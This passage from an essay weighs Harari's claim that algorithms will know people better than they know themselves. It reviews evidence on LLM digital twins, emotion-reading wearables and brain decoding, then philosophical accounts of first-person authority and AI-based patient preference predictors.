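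Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether researchers could use twins to make up for missing participants. In 12 behavioural studies, twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. The researchers then tested twins on a study of how members of the two American parties think the other side sees them, an easier case because knowing someone's party should help. Even then, newer models and richer information didn't reliably reduce the number of people they needed to survey.

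In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) rewrote the survey records of 100 people from *Twin-2K-500* as profiles of their background, decision-making and values. Using these profiles instead of the raw records raised the accuracy of two small GPT-5.4 models by only about 1.2 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the section on values, and it appeared mainly in predictions of what people would buy.

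Private messages might reveal things that surveys miss. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built several imitations of one volunteer from ten years of chats, about 73,000 messages. They mixed the volunteer's real replies with the imitations' replies and asked seven acquaintances and five strangers to rank them by how plausibly the volunteer had written them. The strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, often preferred an imitation's reply to the real one. The acquaintances ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation's.

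The experiment suggests that it is much easier for a language model to sound like a plausible person than to sound like a particular person to those who know her. Fine-tuning helped the imitations copy the volunteer's style, and looking up her old messages helped them state her opinions accurately. Using more years of messages brought their wording closer to hers, but the gains levelled off after about eight years, perhaps because people change. The experiment used only one volunteer and a small language model, so it can't establish how well the method could work. A leading model with the same archive might fool some of her friends.

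On survey questions about attitudes and circumstances, the best twins in Park's 2026 revision match people's answers about 73 percent of the time, while people match their own answers 79.5 percent of the time when asked again two weeks later. These twins capture something individual. In a check on 200 participants, their answers matched the person's 73 percent of the time and those of a model with no information about the person 64 percent of the time. The demographic twins matched the uninformed model more often (75 percent) than the person (61 percent).

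This result is much better than Peng's or Ahn's, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain direct answers to about 10 percent of the survey questions and grounds for inferring the answers to another 40 percent. For example, someone who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Ahn's twins also did better when the material was relevant to the question. They recovered about a quarter of the lasting question-specific differences in people's support for policies, but less than 1 percent on most other questions. Twins seem fairly good at inferring what follows from things a person has said, but poor at guessing tastes the person has never mentioned.

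Interviewing people about themselves for two hours also doesn't seem to reveal much about how they will behave when money is at stake. Park's participants played five economic games for real money, deciding how much to share with others or whether to trust them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of twins given both interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The twins leaned too far toward the choices that would earn the most money.

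The games would be a good way to compare twins with self-knowledge directly. Researchers could ask people beforehand what they would do, ask their twins the same thing, and see whose prediction came closer to the actual choice. Park's team didn't do this, but the retest provides a rough benchmark. A person who predicted that she would make the same choices as last time would be closer, on average, than her twin.

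## Signals from faces, bodies and brains

Recommenders and digital twins work from what people do and say. Harari expects sensors on the body to expose feelings that people hide or haven't noticed. TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018) quotes his list of what the KGB couldn't work out about people: "how you feel, and what you think and what you want". Wristbands and emotion-reading cameras are meant to detect feelings, and brain decoding is meant to recover thoughts, or at least words. There is much less evidence on whether any of these devices can detect what a person wants.

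### From a pulse to a label

Typical wristbands measure heart rate and small variations in the time between beats. Some also measure skin conductance, which rises when the wearer sweats. *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* explains that only the nerves that prepare the body for action control the sweat glands. Skin conductance is therefore a good sign of general arousal, but it does little to distinguish one emotion from another. Cameras track movements of the facial muscles, such as a lowered brow.

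*Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes how researchers usually turn such signals into a label. They provoke a state in the laboratory, for example with an upsetting film, and ask the participants how they feel. They then train a model to match the signals to the answers. The trained model picks the most likely label, such as "angry", for a new minute of signals. Getting this to work in daily life is still the field's main open problem.

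As in the study of Facebook Likes, researchers measure accuracy against people's own reports. If a sensor detects anger that a woman sincerely denies, they count the sensor as wrong. To count it as right, they would need other evidence of her anger, such as her shouting at someone a minute later.

### Faces

A scowl is good evidence of anger only if angry people usually scowl and other people usually don't. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, including studies of infants, remote cultures and people born blind. It found that people make the expected faces more often than chance, but not dependably enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. People also scowl for reasons other than anger.

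Northeastern University's *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quotes Barrett's estimate that angry people scowl about 25 percent of the time. At that rate, a man who is angry in 100 of 1,000 conversations scowls in 25 of those 100. If he also scowls in 5 percent of the other 900, because he is concentrating or the sun is in his eyes, that adds 45 scowls. Only 25 of his 70 scowls, or 36 percent, mean anger. A camera that treats every scowl as anger does better than guessing, but it is wrong about most of his scowls and misses three-quarters of the conversations in which he is angry.

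Other researchers have found much more information in faces. In a 2024 experiment, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos. Viewers' average facial movements during a video predicted their average feeling about it very accurately. Individuals varied a great deal, partly because they felt different things. So a film studio could probably learn from an audience's faces which scene is frightening, even if it couldn't tell whether a particular viewer was frightened. That is enough for testing an advertisement, but it falls short of Harari's claim, which is about knowing each person.

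Better detectors may narrow the difference. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* notes that when people from different cultures label faces in their own words, they agree only on how pleasant and how intense the emotion is. But it adds that a sensitive camera might pick up patterns too faint for people to see.

### Wristbands

In a 2025 study by Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 781 students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for three months and regularly answered questions on their phones about how they felt. The watch uses heart rate and its variability to give a stress score from 0 to 100. For most students, the researchers found "very weak to no associations" between reported stress and the physiological measures, according to Khaleej Times' *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds*. Leiden University (2025) says the watch's tiredness readings are also questionable. The students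 were helping to build an early warning system for depression, so they had no obvious motive to hide their stress.

This doesn't prove that the students were right. The watch may have measured the body correctly, but a body reacts to many things besides stress. *Contextual discriminant validity in wearable stress research across activity and datasets*, published in 2026, reports that heart rate also rises with physical activity, and that average skin conductance and temperature did little to distinguish the tasks people were doing.

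Some laboratory results look far better. *An ensemble deep learning framework for emotion recognition through wearable devices* reports about 99 percent accuracy on nine emotions, both with a Samsung watch and with a headband that records brain activity. With an Empatica wristband, accuracy was about 50 percent. For sadness and awe, the wristband's detailed scores match those of a program that always gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question when the correct answers are evenly split. It would be odd if emotions were so easy to read from one wrist device and impossible to read from another.

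A common flaw in testing can produce near-perfect scores. If researchers train a model on four minutes of data from someone watching a sad film and test it on a fifth minute, the model can succeed by recognising that person's pulse during that session, without having learned anything about sadness. A fairer test uses people whose data was not used in training. *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* cites a model that scored above 98 percent on three states, but whose accuracy collapsed when other researchers separated the data by person.

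One remedy is to fit a model to each person. *A subject-specific mechanistic model of affect*, a 2026 study, related people's ratings of their feelings to 14 measures of brain waves, breathing and blood pressure. For the two participants shown in detail, a personal equation accounted for over 90 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 10 percent for a single equation for everyone. The personal figures make the equations look better than they are, because they measure how well each equation fits the ratings used to build it, not how well it predicts new ones. Still, bodies evidently differ enough that a sensor works much better after its wearer has honestly reported her feelings many times.

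### Words from the brain

Brain decoding has advanced much faster than emotion recognition. The most accurate systems use electrodes that surgeons implant in the brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up faint electrical signals at the scalp, after the skull has blurred them. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields, which pass through bone with less distortion. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which shows where the brain is active but changes too slowly to follow individual words.

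Implants can now decode attempted speech with few errors. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a man with ALS, a disease that paralyses the muscles, whose implant decoded the words he tried to say. Within 16 hours of use, its word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the real sentence) was 2.7 percent. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) decoded attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. Two paralysed people used the system after as few as 30 practice sentences, and Mass General Brigham puts one user's word error rate at 1.6 percent.

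Typing also gives the best results without surgery. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) introduced Meta's Brain2Qwerty. Volunteers memorised a short sentence and typed it while a scanner recorded their brain activity. One network guessed each letter from half a second of signals around the keystroke, another used the rest of the sentence to improve the guesses, and a language model corrected the result. The published version got 29 percent of characters wrong with MEG, according to Dolan's *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgically implanted chips* (2026). Zhang, Levy and colleagues then recorded nine people for 10 hours each and reduced the word error rate to 39 percent (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) puts the best participant's rate at 22 percent and the previous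 rate for other non-invasive methods at 92 percent.

The signal seems to come largely from the parts of the brain that move the fingers, so this decoder can read little from someone who sits still and thinks. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) adds that the scanner fills a room.

Researchers have also tried to decode words that people hear, but some of the reported progress did not come from decoding brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) examines a popular method that cuts a recording into overlapping three-second pieces, one starting at each word. The overlap reveals how long each word lasted, so a network can tell "the" from a long word without using any brain activity. When choosing among 50 common words, the method was right 22.3 percent of the time on real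 recordings and 22.0 percent on artificial signals containing no brain data.

When Jayalath and Parker Jones made the network decode each word separately, accuracy fell to 9.5 percent, but the guesses became more useful. Using these guesses with a language model and five recordings of each word, they achieved a word error rate of 36.6 percent, with a 92-word vocabulary and the start of every word known in advance. With one recording, it was 65.6 percent. Yang and Duan (2026), in *MEG2text*, report a system that puts the right word among its ten best guesses 64 percent of the time.

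Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, is closest to what Harari has in mind. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) asked paralysed people with brain implants to imagine saying sentences shown on a screen. When decoding used a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates for three people were 14, 24 and 33 percent. With 125,000 words, they ranged from 26 to 54 percent for two people.

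Results without surgery are much weaker. In *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) had one man silently repeat a digit 12,000 times in a magnetically shielded room. Their model identified the digit 22.6 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. The digit was on a screen while he imagined saying it, so some of the signal may have come from seeing it.

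| Study | What the person did | People | Equipment | Training data per person | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* | Tried to speak | 1 | Implant | Up to 16 hours of use | 2.7% of words |
| Jude and colleagues | Tried to type | 2 | Implant | As few as 30 sentences | 1.6% of words (one person) |
| Kunz and colleagues | Imagined saying sentences | 2 | Implant | Up to an hour, plus earlier attempts to speak | 26–54% of words |
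| Zhang and colleagues | Typed | 9 | MEG | 10 hours | 39% of words |
| Jayalath and Parker Jones | Listened, five times per word | 1 | MEG | About 80 hours | 36.6% of words |
| Kwon and colleagues | Imagined saying a digit | 1 | MEG | About 4 hours | 77.4% of digits |

Everyone listed in the table cooperated, at least by supplying training data. But a trained decoder can sometimes pick up words the person never meant to share. Kunz and colleagues asked two participants to count coloured shapes, without telling them to count in words, and the numbers they decoded rose as the counting went on. The team also found ways to prevent such leaks. In one, the decoder stays off until the user thinks of a keyword, and it detected the keyword correctly 98.75 percent of the time. This safeguard protects the user only if whoever controls the decoder chooses to use it.

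Training is also getting faster. Airhart (2025) reports that a team at the University of Texas at Austin cut the time its fMRI decoder needs with a new person from 16 hours to one. Brain2Qwerty's accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time the data double, with no sign yet of levelling off. Of the terms in Harari's equation, however, computing and data have contributed more to the recent gains than biological knowledge has. Zhang and colleagues credit deep learning, language models and AI agents that improved the software.

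Spontaneous thought may be harder to decode just by adding data. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, points out that nobody can match recordings of a person's natural inner monologue to the right words, because there is no independent record of what she was thinking. Jain used silent reading as a substitute. After about 49 hours of recordings from one person, a decoder identified words better than chance and was still improving.

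### From words and arousal to wants

Kunz and colleagues came closest to testing for wants when they asked participants to think about things such as a favourite food or film quote. Their decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. The researchers suspect that much private thought never forms clear sentences, at least in the part of the brain they recorded.

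A future decoder that transcribed inner speech perfectly would cause a terrible loss of privacy and be very useful to a blackmailer, but on its own it would not let an outsider know a woman better than she knows herself. It would record what she tells herself, including anything that isn't true. If Harari had worn one at 16, it would presumably have recorded the thoughts of a boy who didn't know he was gay.

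Arousal can reveal a reaction that a person hasn't put into words, but it doesn't show what the reaction means. If Amazon detects that a reader's blood pressure jumps at a sentence in *War and Peace*, it learns that the sentence affected her. She may have loved it, found it unbearable, or found it unbearable and still been glad to have read it. To find out whether she wants more books like it, Amazon would have to ask her or see what she buys next, which it can already do without measuring her blood pressure. Many desires, such as the desire to have children, also persist at moments when they produce no signal.

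A company could skip inferring emotions and train a model to predict a customer's purchases from her pulse and clicks together. The sensors would be commercially useful if the pulse data improved the predictions even slightly. But the model would still be predicting her next choice, with all the problems of inferring wants from behaviour.

### The bracelet

Harari imagines that the North Korean bracelet will monitor blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity around the clock, so that a man who claps and smiles at the leader's speech can't hide his anger. No wristband makes brain recordings like those above, which needed implants, scalp electrodes or scanners, so the bracelet would have to rely mainly on signs of arousal. A man's heart may beat faster because he is angry, but also because he is thrilled by the speech, afraid of the bracelet or clapping hard.

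The police could detect anger more accurately if they knew how each man's body reacts when he is angry, but he has good reason not to tell them. They could provoke him and record his reaction, but they would still have to distinguish anger at the leader from anger about a neighbour or aching feet.

Repeated readings would help them more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 listeners are angry at every speech, and the bracelet raises an alarm at 80 percent of speeches for an angry listener and 20 percent for a loyal one. After one speech, it would flag 40 angry listeners and 190 loyal ones. If the police arrested only people with at least seven alarms in ten speeches, they would catch about 44 angry listeners and about one loyal listener, provided the false alarms were random.

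They probably wouldn't be. If a tenth of the loyal listeners were so excited or nervous at every speech that they set off the alarm as often as the angry ones, the police would arrest about 84 loyal people along with the 44. More speeches wouldn't fix this, because the same loyal people would keep setting off the alarm.

A dictator might accept those numbers. Harari's claim that the bracelet would reveal what people feel is therefore less well supported than his fear of what a regime would do with it. People who believe it can detect anger will be afraid to get angry, whether or not it works.

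## Whether a better prediction can replace a person's own word

Suppose engineers overcame the limits of sensors and digital twins and built a machine that predicted what a woman wants more accurately than she could. Harari's fourth premise is that authority over her decisions would then pass to the machine. Whether it should pass depends on why other people take her word for what she wants. If they take it because she is the best source of evidence, a more accurate machine should replace her. But several philosophers think that people who say what they want are often doing more than giving evidence.

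### Taking people at their word

First-person authority is the special standing of a person's own statements about what she believes, wants or intends. Casey Doyle, a philosopher at Binghamton University, writes in *There's Something About Authority* (2021) that when someone says what is consciously on her mind, others should presume it's true, and they can defeat that presumption only if they can explain how she went wrong. Victoria McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007), gives the example of someone who says she yearns for plum pudding. Her behaviour can defeat the claim only if it counts strongly against it and there is some reasonable account of her mistake.

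The experiments on introspection seem to threaten this standing, because people in them gave false reasons for their choices. *Introduction: self-knowledge in perspective* separates two questions that philosophers often treat as one: what makes people's reports about their own minds especially likely to be knowledge, and why people ordinarily accept such reports without challenge. Evidence that the reports are inaccurate bears directly on the first question, but it bears on the second only if people accept the reports because they are accurate.

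A machine that produced only a number would struggle to defeat Doyle's presumption. If it gave a 94 percent probability that a woman doesn't want the child she says she wants, the number wouldn't show what had misled her. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues more generally that accuracy can't make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding. That may be right about the word "expert", but people sensibly rely on barometers even though barometers have no understanding. A long enough record could also substitute for an explanation. If 95 of the last 100 people who disagreed with the machine later admitted they had been wrong, the next person to disagree would be rash to ignore its prediction.

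The presumption also covers less than Harari's examples do. It covers what a person wants now, but not how agreeable she is or whether she will be happy as a doctor in ten years. On those questions her judgment is one among several, and if a machine has a better record, she has reason to believe its answer over her own.

### Reporting a want and settling it

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) contains the best-known argument that a person is not just a witness to her own mind. Suppose someone asks a woman whether she wants to move to Lisbon. She could answer as an observer would, by noting how often she looks at flats there and how her mood lifts when friends mention the city. Or she could think about Lisbon itself, weighing the job on offer there against her mother's poor health. In the second case, she is settling what to want rather than guessing at a desire she already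 has. If all goes well, she wants to move because she has concluded that moving is worth it.

McGeer, who defends a similar view, calls the result "maker's knowledge". She retells Moran's thought experiment about a woman who observes everything in her own mind with complete accuracy but may be unable to affect any of it. This woman would do better than every participant in the introspection experiments. Yet she would watch her desires come and go as a telepath watches someone else's, and something would be deeply wrong with her. Perfect access to her own mind wouldn't give her the authority that ordinary people have.

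Harari's machine, like the telepath, could only predict how she would settle the question of Lisbon, however accurate it became. Moran can therefore accept that the machine is accurate and still deny that authority passes to it. On Moran's account, a man's first-person authority is more the idea that "it is his business what he thinks about something" than the idea that he knows best what he thinks, so he keeps that authority even when somebody else becomes better informed.

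This answer is good for some wants and poor for others. A desire to change jobs usually responds to reasons. Hunger doesn't go away when someone judges it a bad time for lunch, and people can rarely argue themselves into or out of sexual attraction. With wants like these, a person is much closer to an observer of herself, and a sensor might observe better. Harari's strongest example, his attraction to men, is a want of this kind. But the decisions he expects people to hand over, such as what to study and whom to marry, mostly require them to settle what to want.

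Critics also complain that Moran makes ordinary wanting too intellectual. Few people who want a quiet life reasoned their way to wanting it, yet nobody doubts them when they say they want one. Moran could reply that a want needn't begin in deliberation, as long as it would go away if the person came to see nothing good in it. That seems true of wanting a quiet life, but less true of a woman who still longs for her former husband after deciding, for excellent reasons, that she is better off without him. She knows about the longing and speaks about it with authority, even though reasoning didn't produce it and can't end it.

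### Keeping to what one has settled

Moran and McGeer disagree about what happens after someone has made up her mind. Moran holds that when her reasoning goes well, its conclusion is itself what she now believes or wants. If she has to produce a desire in herself through training, drugs or the help of friends, Moran considers her passive toward it: "It is inflicted on me, even if I am the one inflicting it."

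McGeer finds Moran's standard too strict. A beginner pilot may know that she should trust her instruments over her bodily sense of direction but find that sense hard to resist under stress, so she does well to have a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot. In McGeer's other example, from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, the vicar Farebrother loves Mary Garth but has resolved to help his young friend Fred win her. When Fred starts gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances, so he confesses the temptation to Fred, which makes it harder to give in. By Moran's standard, Farebrother is managing himself from the outside, but McGeer thinks he is admirably exercising authority over his own mind.

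For McGeer, this authority consists largely in living up to what one says. People rely on each other's statements about what they want and hold each other to them. Someone whose conduct doesn't fit her words can change her conduct, take back her words, or explain the mismatch.

McGeer's account gives machines a larger role than Moran's does. An app that warns a drinker which evenings usually go badly for him works like the pilot's buzzer. Records could also show a woman that she has said for six years that she wants to write a novel and has never written a page. She can then start the novel or admit that she no longer wants to write one, and no machine can do either for her. But if she does neither and keeps saying she wants to write it, other people have good reason to stop believing her. So on McGeer's account, some people could lose some of their authority as records improve, which is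 a modest version of what Harari predicts.

### Algorithms as judges of the mind

Doyle applied this approach to algorithms in *Listening to algorithms* (2024), which starts from the thought that something is out of place about handing an inquiry into one's own mind to AI. He compares this to the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, people feel entitled to be exceptions to a verdict that rests on a certain kind of evidence. Suppose that 98 of the 100 people in a shop during a riot stole something. Each of them is 98 percent likely to be a thief, but few people would want a court to convict anyone on that figure alone. Similarly, a woman who learns that 98 percent of people whose data match hers want to leave their husbands can object that the question is what *she* wants. Doyle takes this entitlement to support agentialism, the view that first-person authority comes from a person's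 agency over her own mind.

The comparison is strongest when someone else acts on the verdict, as when an employer passes a woman over for promotion because a model predicts she wants to leave. It's weaker when she consults the model herself, since nobody is imposing anything on her. The wife's case also differs from the honest shopper's in a way that helps Doyle. The shopper is an exception because of what she has already done, and she can only hope the court finds out. The wife may still be making up her mind, in which case she can become an exception by deciding to stay.

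Researchers in the Netherlands have studied the same conflict as "algorithmic authority". iHub's *Do algorithms know better?*, a project on first-person authority in the age of big data, starts from the pressure that knowledgeable algorithms put on the liberal idea that individuals know best. The philosopher Fleur Jongepier of Radboud University asks when it is good or bad to listen to algorithms more than to individuals. According to the Heineken Prizes, which honoured her in 2022, she worries that organisations that rely on algorithms increasingly treat people as objects. A person's point of view becomes a fact about her that others can use to guide or manipulate her. If a passenger complains that a railway has cut her evening train, the company could answer her, or it could record a high risk of losing a customer and send her a voucher. The voucher might please her more, but sending it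 doesn't treat her complaint as something that could be right or wrong.

In *Better than they know themselves?*, Liran Razinsky (2023) replies to Harari's story about the eye-tracker. The program might have classified Harari as gay at 14, but Razinsky argues that this differs from what Harari came to know at 21. Coming to understand oneself as gay, with whatever crisis or relief that brings, is part of what makes a person's homosexuality what it is, so a machine can't give someone that knowledge without the process.

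Razinsky is right that a classification cannot replace that process. But he goes too far in denying that the program's finding would have anything to do with knowing Harari. Harari wonders how he could have missed something for years, which makes sense only if it was already true of him then.

Razinsky also argues that people know themselves badly and that these failures are essential to being a subject, so a perfect knowledge that bypassed them would not be knowledge of the person. This argument is less convincing. A wife who knows that her husband is vain, and that he has no idea of it, doesn't know him any less well than if he knew it too.

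### Learning about oneself from outside

People often learn about themselves from outside evidence, and most don't feel they lose any authority by it. A therapist may point out that a client always cancels his session after visiting his father, and the client may conclude that he is angry with his father. Algorithms can provide similar hints. The New World's *everyday philosophy on knowing yourself* describes a woman named House, whose Netflix recommendations seemed to reflect her bisexuality before she was aware of it. Spotify recommended her a playlist described as "sapphic". The column adds that plenty of people who enjoy such films and songs are neither gay nor bisexual.

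The therapist's client could take the news in two ways. He might believe it as he would believe a blood test, while seeing nothing in his father's conduct to be angry about. McGeer would say that he is then alienated from his anger, because he knows of it only as other people do. Or he might begin to see that his father treated him badly, and be angry with him for that. He can then speak for his anger with first-person authority, even though he needed the therapist's help to recognise it. House's story is similar. Her recommendations turned out to be right, but her own later realisation distinguished her from the straight viewers who got the same ones.

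A person can learn from a machine without deferring to it if she can test the result against her own thoughts and feelings. A therapist's client can ask for the therapist's reasons and argue with them, whereas a film recommender just gives its user another film. *Track Thyself?* (2024), which covers fitness trackers and genetic tests as well as recommenders, argues that technology supplies much self-knowledge but tends to hinder critical thinking about that knowledge. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, finds that recommenders can both help and harm people's capacity to be their authentic selves, which he takes to involve understanding themselves.

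### Telling someone what she will do

A machine that advises people differs from one that only watches them, because the person who gets the advice can react to it. Suppose a screen tells a woman that she will accept the job in Lisbon. What she does next could follow any of four rules:

1. She accepts, whichever prediction she sees.
2. She declines, whichever prediction she sees.
3. She does whatever the screen predicts.
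4. She does the opposite.

A displayed prediction is correct only if it matches what she does after reading it. The machine can display a correct prediction under the first three rules but not under the fourth, where she declines if it displays "accept" and accepts if it displays "decline".

A free person who always does the opposite of the prediction she is shown is still very easy to predict, provided nobody tells her the correct prediction before she acts. The machine could put a second prediction in a sealed envelope, stating that the screen will show "accept" and that she will therefore decline. When she opened the envelope afterwards, she would find that it was right. Defying predictions doesn't require free will either. An electrician could wire a lamp to switch on whenever someone types "off" and to switch off whenever someone types "on", so that nobody could type in a correct prediction.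 And not everyone is able to defy a prediction. A heavy drinker who learns that he will have another drink may badly want to prove the prediction wrong and have the drink anyway.

Forecasts in the form of probabilities can sometimes avoid the problem. Suppose that when the screen displays a probability *p* that she will accept, the true probability becomes

0.9 − 0.6*p*

If the screen shows 80 percent, her chance of accepting falls to 42 percent, so the forecast is badly wrong. A forecast of 56.25 percent would be correct, because her chance of accepting would then be exactly 56.25 percent. The economist Herbert Simon made this point about election forecasts in 1954. Publishing a forecast may change how people vote, but if the vote changes smoothly with the published figure, at least one figure will be correct once published. That forecast may be less informative, as it is here, where it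 makes her decision look close to a coin toss. No figure is correct for a woman who always does whatever the screen shows to be less likely, because her response jumps at 50 percent.

Telling someone a prediction about her own choice matters more for authority than for predictability. "You will accept" is not a reason to accept the job. It is only a guess about how she will weigh the job, so she still has to weigh it herself rather than treat the guess as settling the matter. Other forecasts do give her reasons. "You will probably be lonely there" counts against going. Similarly, "You will probably drink if you go to the party" gives a recovering alcoholic a reason to stay at home, and the warning succeeds if he does.

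All this protects her only if she hears the forecast. In Harari's story, Coca-Cola never tells him what it has found out. Razinsky adds that companies' predictions help bring about what they predict, because they determine which options people see.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

A prediction has the strongest claim to replace a person's word when the person can neither decide nor object, as when a patient is in a coma. Doctors often have no written instructions for such a patient, because most people never write an advance directive, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. In many countries, doctors then turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference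 Prediction* (2026) divides this standard, known as substituted judgment, into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A machine could help only with predicting what the patient would have decided.

Surrogates predict patients' preferences moderately well. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects studies that compared patients' stated preferences with their surrogates' predictions. The median agreement was 71 percent, and the middle half of the results lay between 64 and 75 percent. In one of these studies, from 1994, agreement averaged 67 percent across 50 patient-surrogate pairs, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand predicted them more accurately. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that such discussions may not make surrogates much more accurate, and seem mainly to reduce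 the number who say they don't know.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) goes further, asserting that surrogates do no better than chance. On a yes-or-no question, 71 percent accuracy is clearly better than a coin toss. But in a study where most patients agreed, a stranger who always guessed the most common answer could score about as well, so some surrogates may know less about the patient than their scores suggest.

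In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various medical scenarios. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would probably want. If 73 of 100 such people would refuse a ventilator, doctors who followed the model would be right about 73 of every 100 similar patients and wrong about 27, without knowing which. Critics objected that even accurate predictions don't respect the patient, because they ignore her own values and reasons.

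A group led by Brian Earp responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on text written by or about the patient to serve as her digital twin for medical choices. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer their many critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They have not finished a prototype, but they cite a similar system, built with somewhat different methods, that had an average accuracy of up to 70.6 percent, about as good as a typical surrogate. Two of that system's developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier called it overly optimistic to expect such a system soon.

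Earp and colleagues also cite an accuracy of about 85 percent for the interview twins that Park's team built, but that figure is adjusted for inconsistency in people's own answers, and the questions weren't about medical treatment. A better argument for the personalised predictor is that it might spare relatives some distress. Many surrogates feel solely responsible for a life-or-death guess, and might find comfort in a second opinion based on the patient's own words.

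Nobody can check a prediction about a patient who dies without waking, and a patient who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. Researchers therefore test surrogates and machines on competent people, comparing the predictions with what those people say they would want in hypothetical scenarios. Their answers are an imperfect guide to what they would want later. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Such changes limit every method, including a directive the patient wrote herself.

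Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised predictor is unnecessary if the patient's messages contain clear evidence of what she wanted, because her family can read them directly, with more context than the model can preserve. If the messages don't contain such evidence, the predictor is unhelpful, because it will produce a plausible answer that reflects, at best, what people in general want. The second claim fits the tests of digital twins, which inferred things from what people had said far better than they guessed tastes that people had never mentioned. The first claim is less persuasive, because a family at a hospital bedside can't read twenty years of messages. But that is also a reason to use software that finds the relevant messages and shows them to the family, without imitating the patient.

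Some critics object that no prediction, however accurate, can respect autonomy, because autonomy involves more than getting what one would have preferred. Moran's account partly supports them, since the model doesn't settle anything on the patient's behalf, though her sister doesn't either. Makins (2024), in *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, argues that much of the disagreement comes from overlooking the difference between predicting and deciding. Relatives and doctors can treat a prediction as evidence, alongside what they remember of the patient, and remain responsible for the decision. If she never thought about ventilators, she may also have no settled preference for anyone to find.

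A proposal that Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style avoids most of these difficulties. The predictor would draft an advance directive while the person is still competent, and she would then approve or correct it. Errors in the draft would do little harm if she read it carefully, and whatever she endorsed would become her own word.

### Competent patients

In 2023 one commentator asked whether the case for tools that predict patients' wishes might also lead doctors to overrule competent patients, though the commentator did not recommend this. Advocates want these tools partly because relatives have a biased view of what the patient wants. But patients are biased too, so if bias is a reason to prefer a machine to a surrogate, it might also seem to be a reason to prefer a machine to the patient.

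The existing evidence can't support replacing a person's word with a prediction, because the tests of these predictors, like those of Facebook Likes and digital twins, treat people's own answers as correct. To show that a machine knew better, researchers would need another standard, such as what patients say months after treatment. Even with that evidence, a patient who refuses an operation is deciding what may be done to her body, not only predicting that she will be glad she refused. A surrogate who speaks for an unconscious patient has no such authority of her own.

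A more realistic danger is that doctors will treat disagreement with the predictor as a sign that the patient is confused. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients lack the capacity to decide, and that half of them choose something the predictor didn't predict. Of the other 950, it correctly predicts the choices of 71 percent. Doctors who questioned every patient who disagreed with it would question 25 who lacked capacity and about 275 who were competent. If the predictor were right for 95 percent of competent patients, doctors would question about 48 of them, roughly two-thirds of all the patients they questioned.

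## Handing decisions to machines

A doctor who treats a patient's disagreement with a predictor as confusion is interfering with the patient. But people can also hand over decisions without any interference. They ask a machine for advice, find it useful and let it take over more of the decision.

### From oracle to sovereign

In a passage of *Homo Deus* that Chace quotes, Harari suggests that algorithms will start as oracles, which only give advice, but "may well evolve into agents and finally into sovereigns". An agent acts on a goal set by a person, while a sovereign also sets the goal. Shortform's *AI, Humanity, and the Future of the Species*, a summary of the book, illustrates this with a map app. As an oracle, the app recommends a route that the driver can ignore. As an agent, it drives her car to the address she enters. As a sovereign, it might send half the drivers down another road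 to prevent a jam, without asking them.

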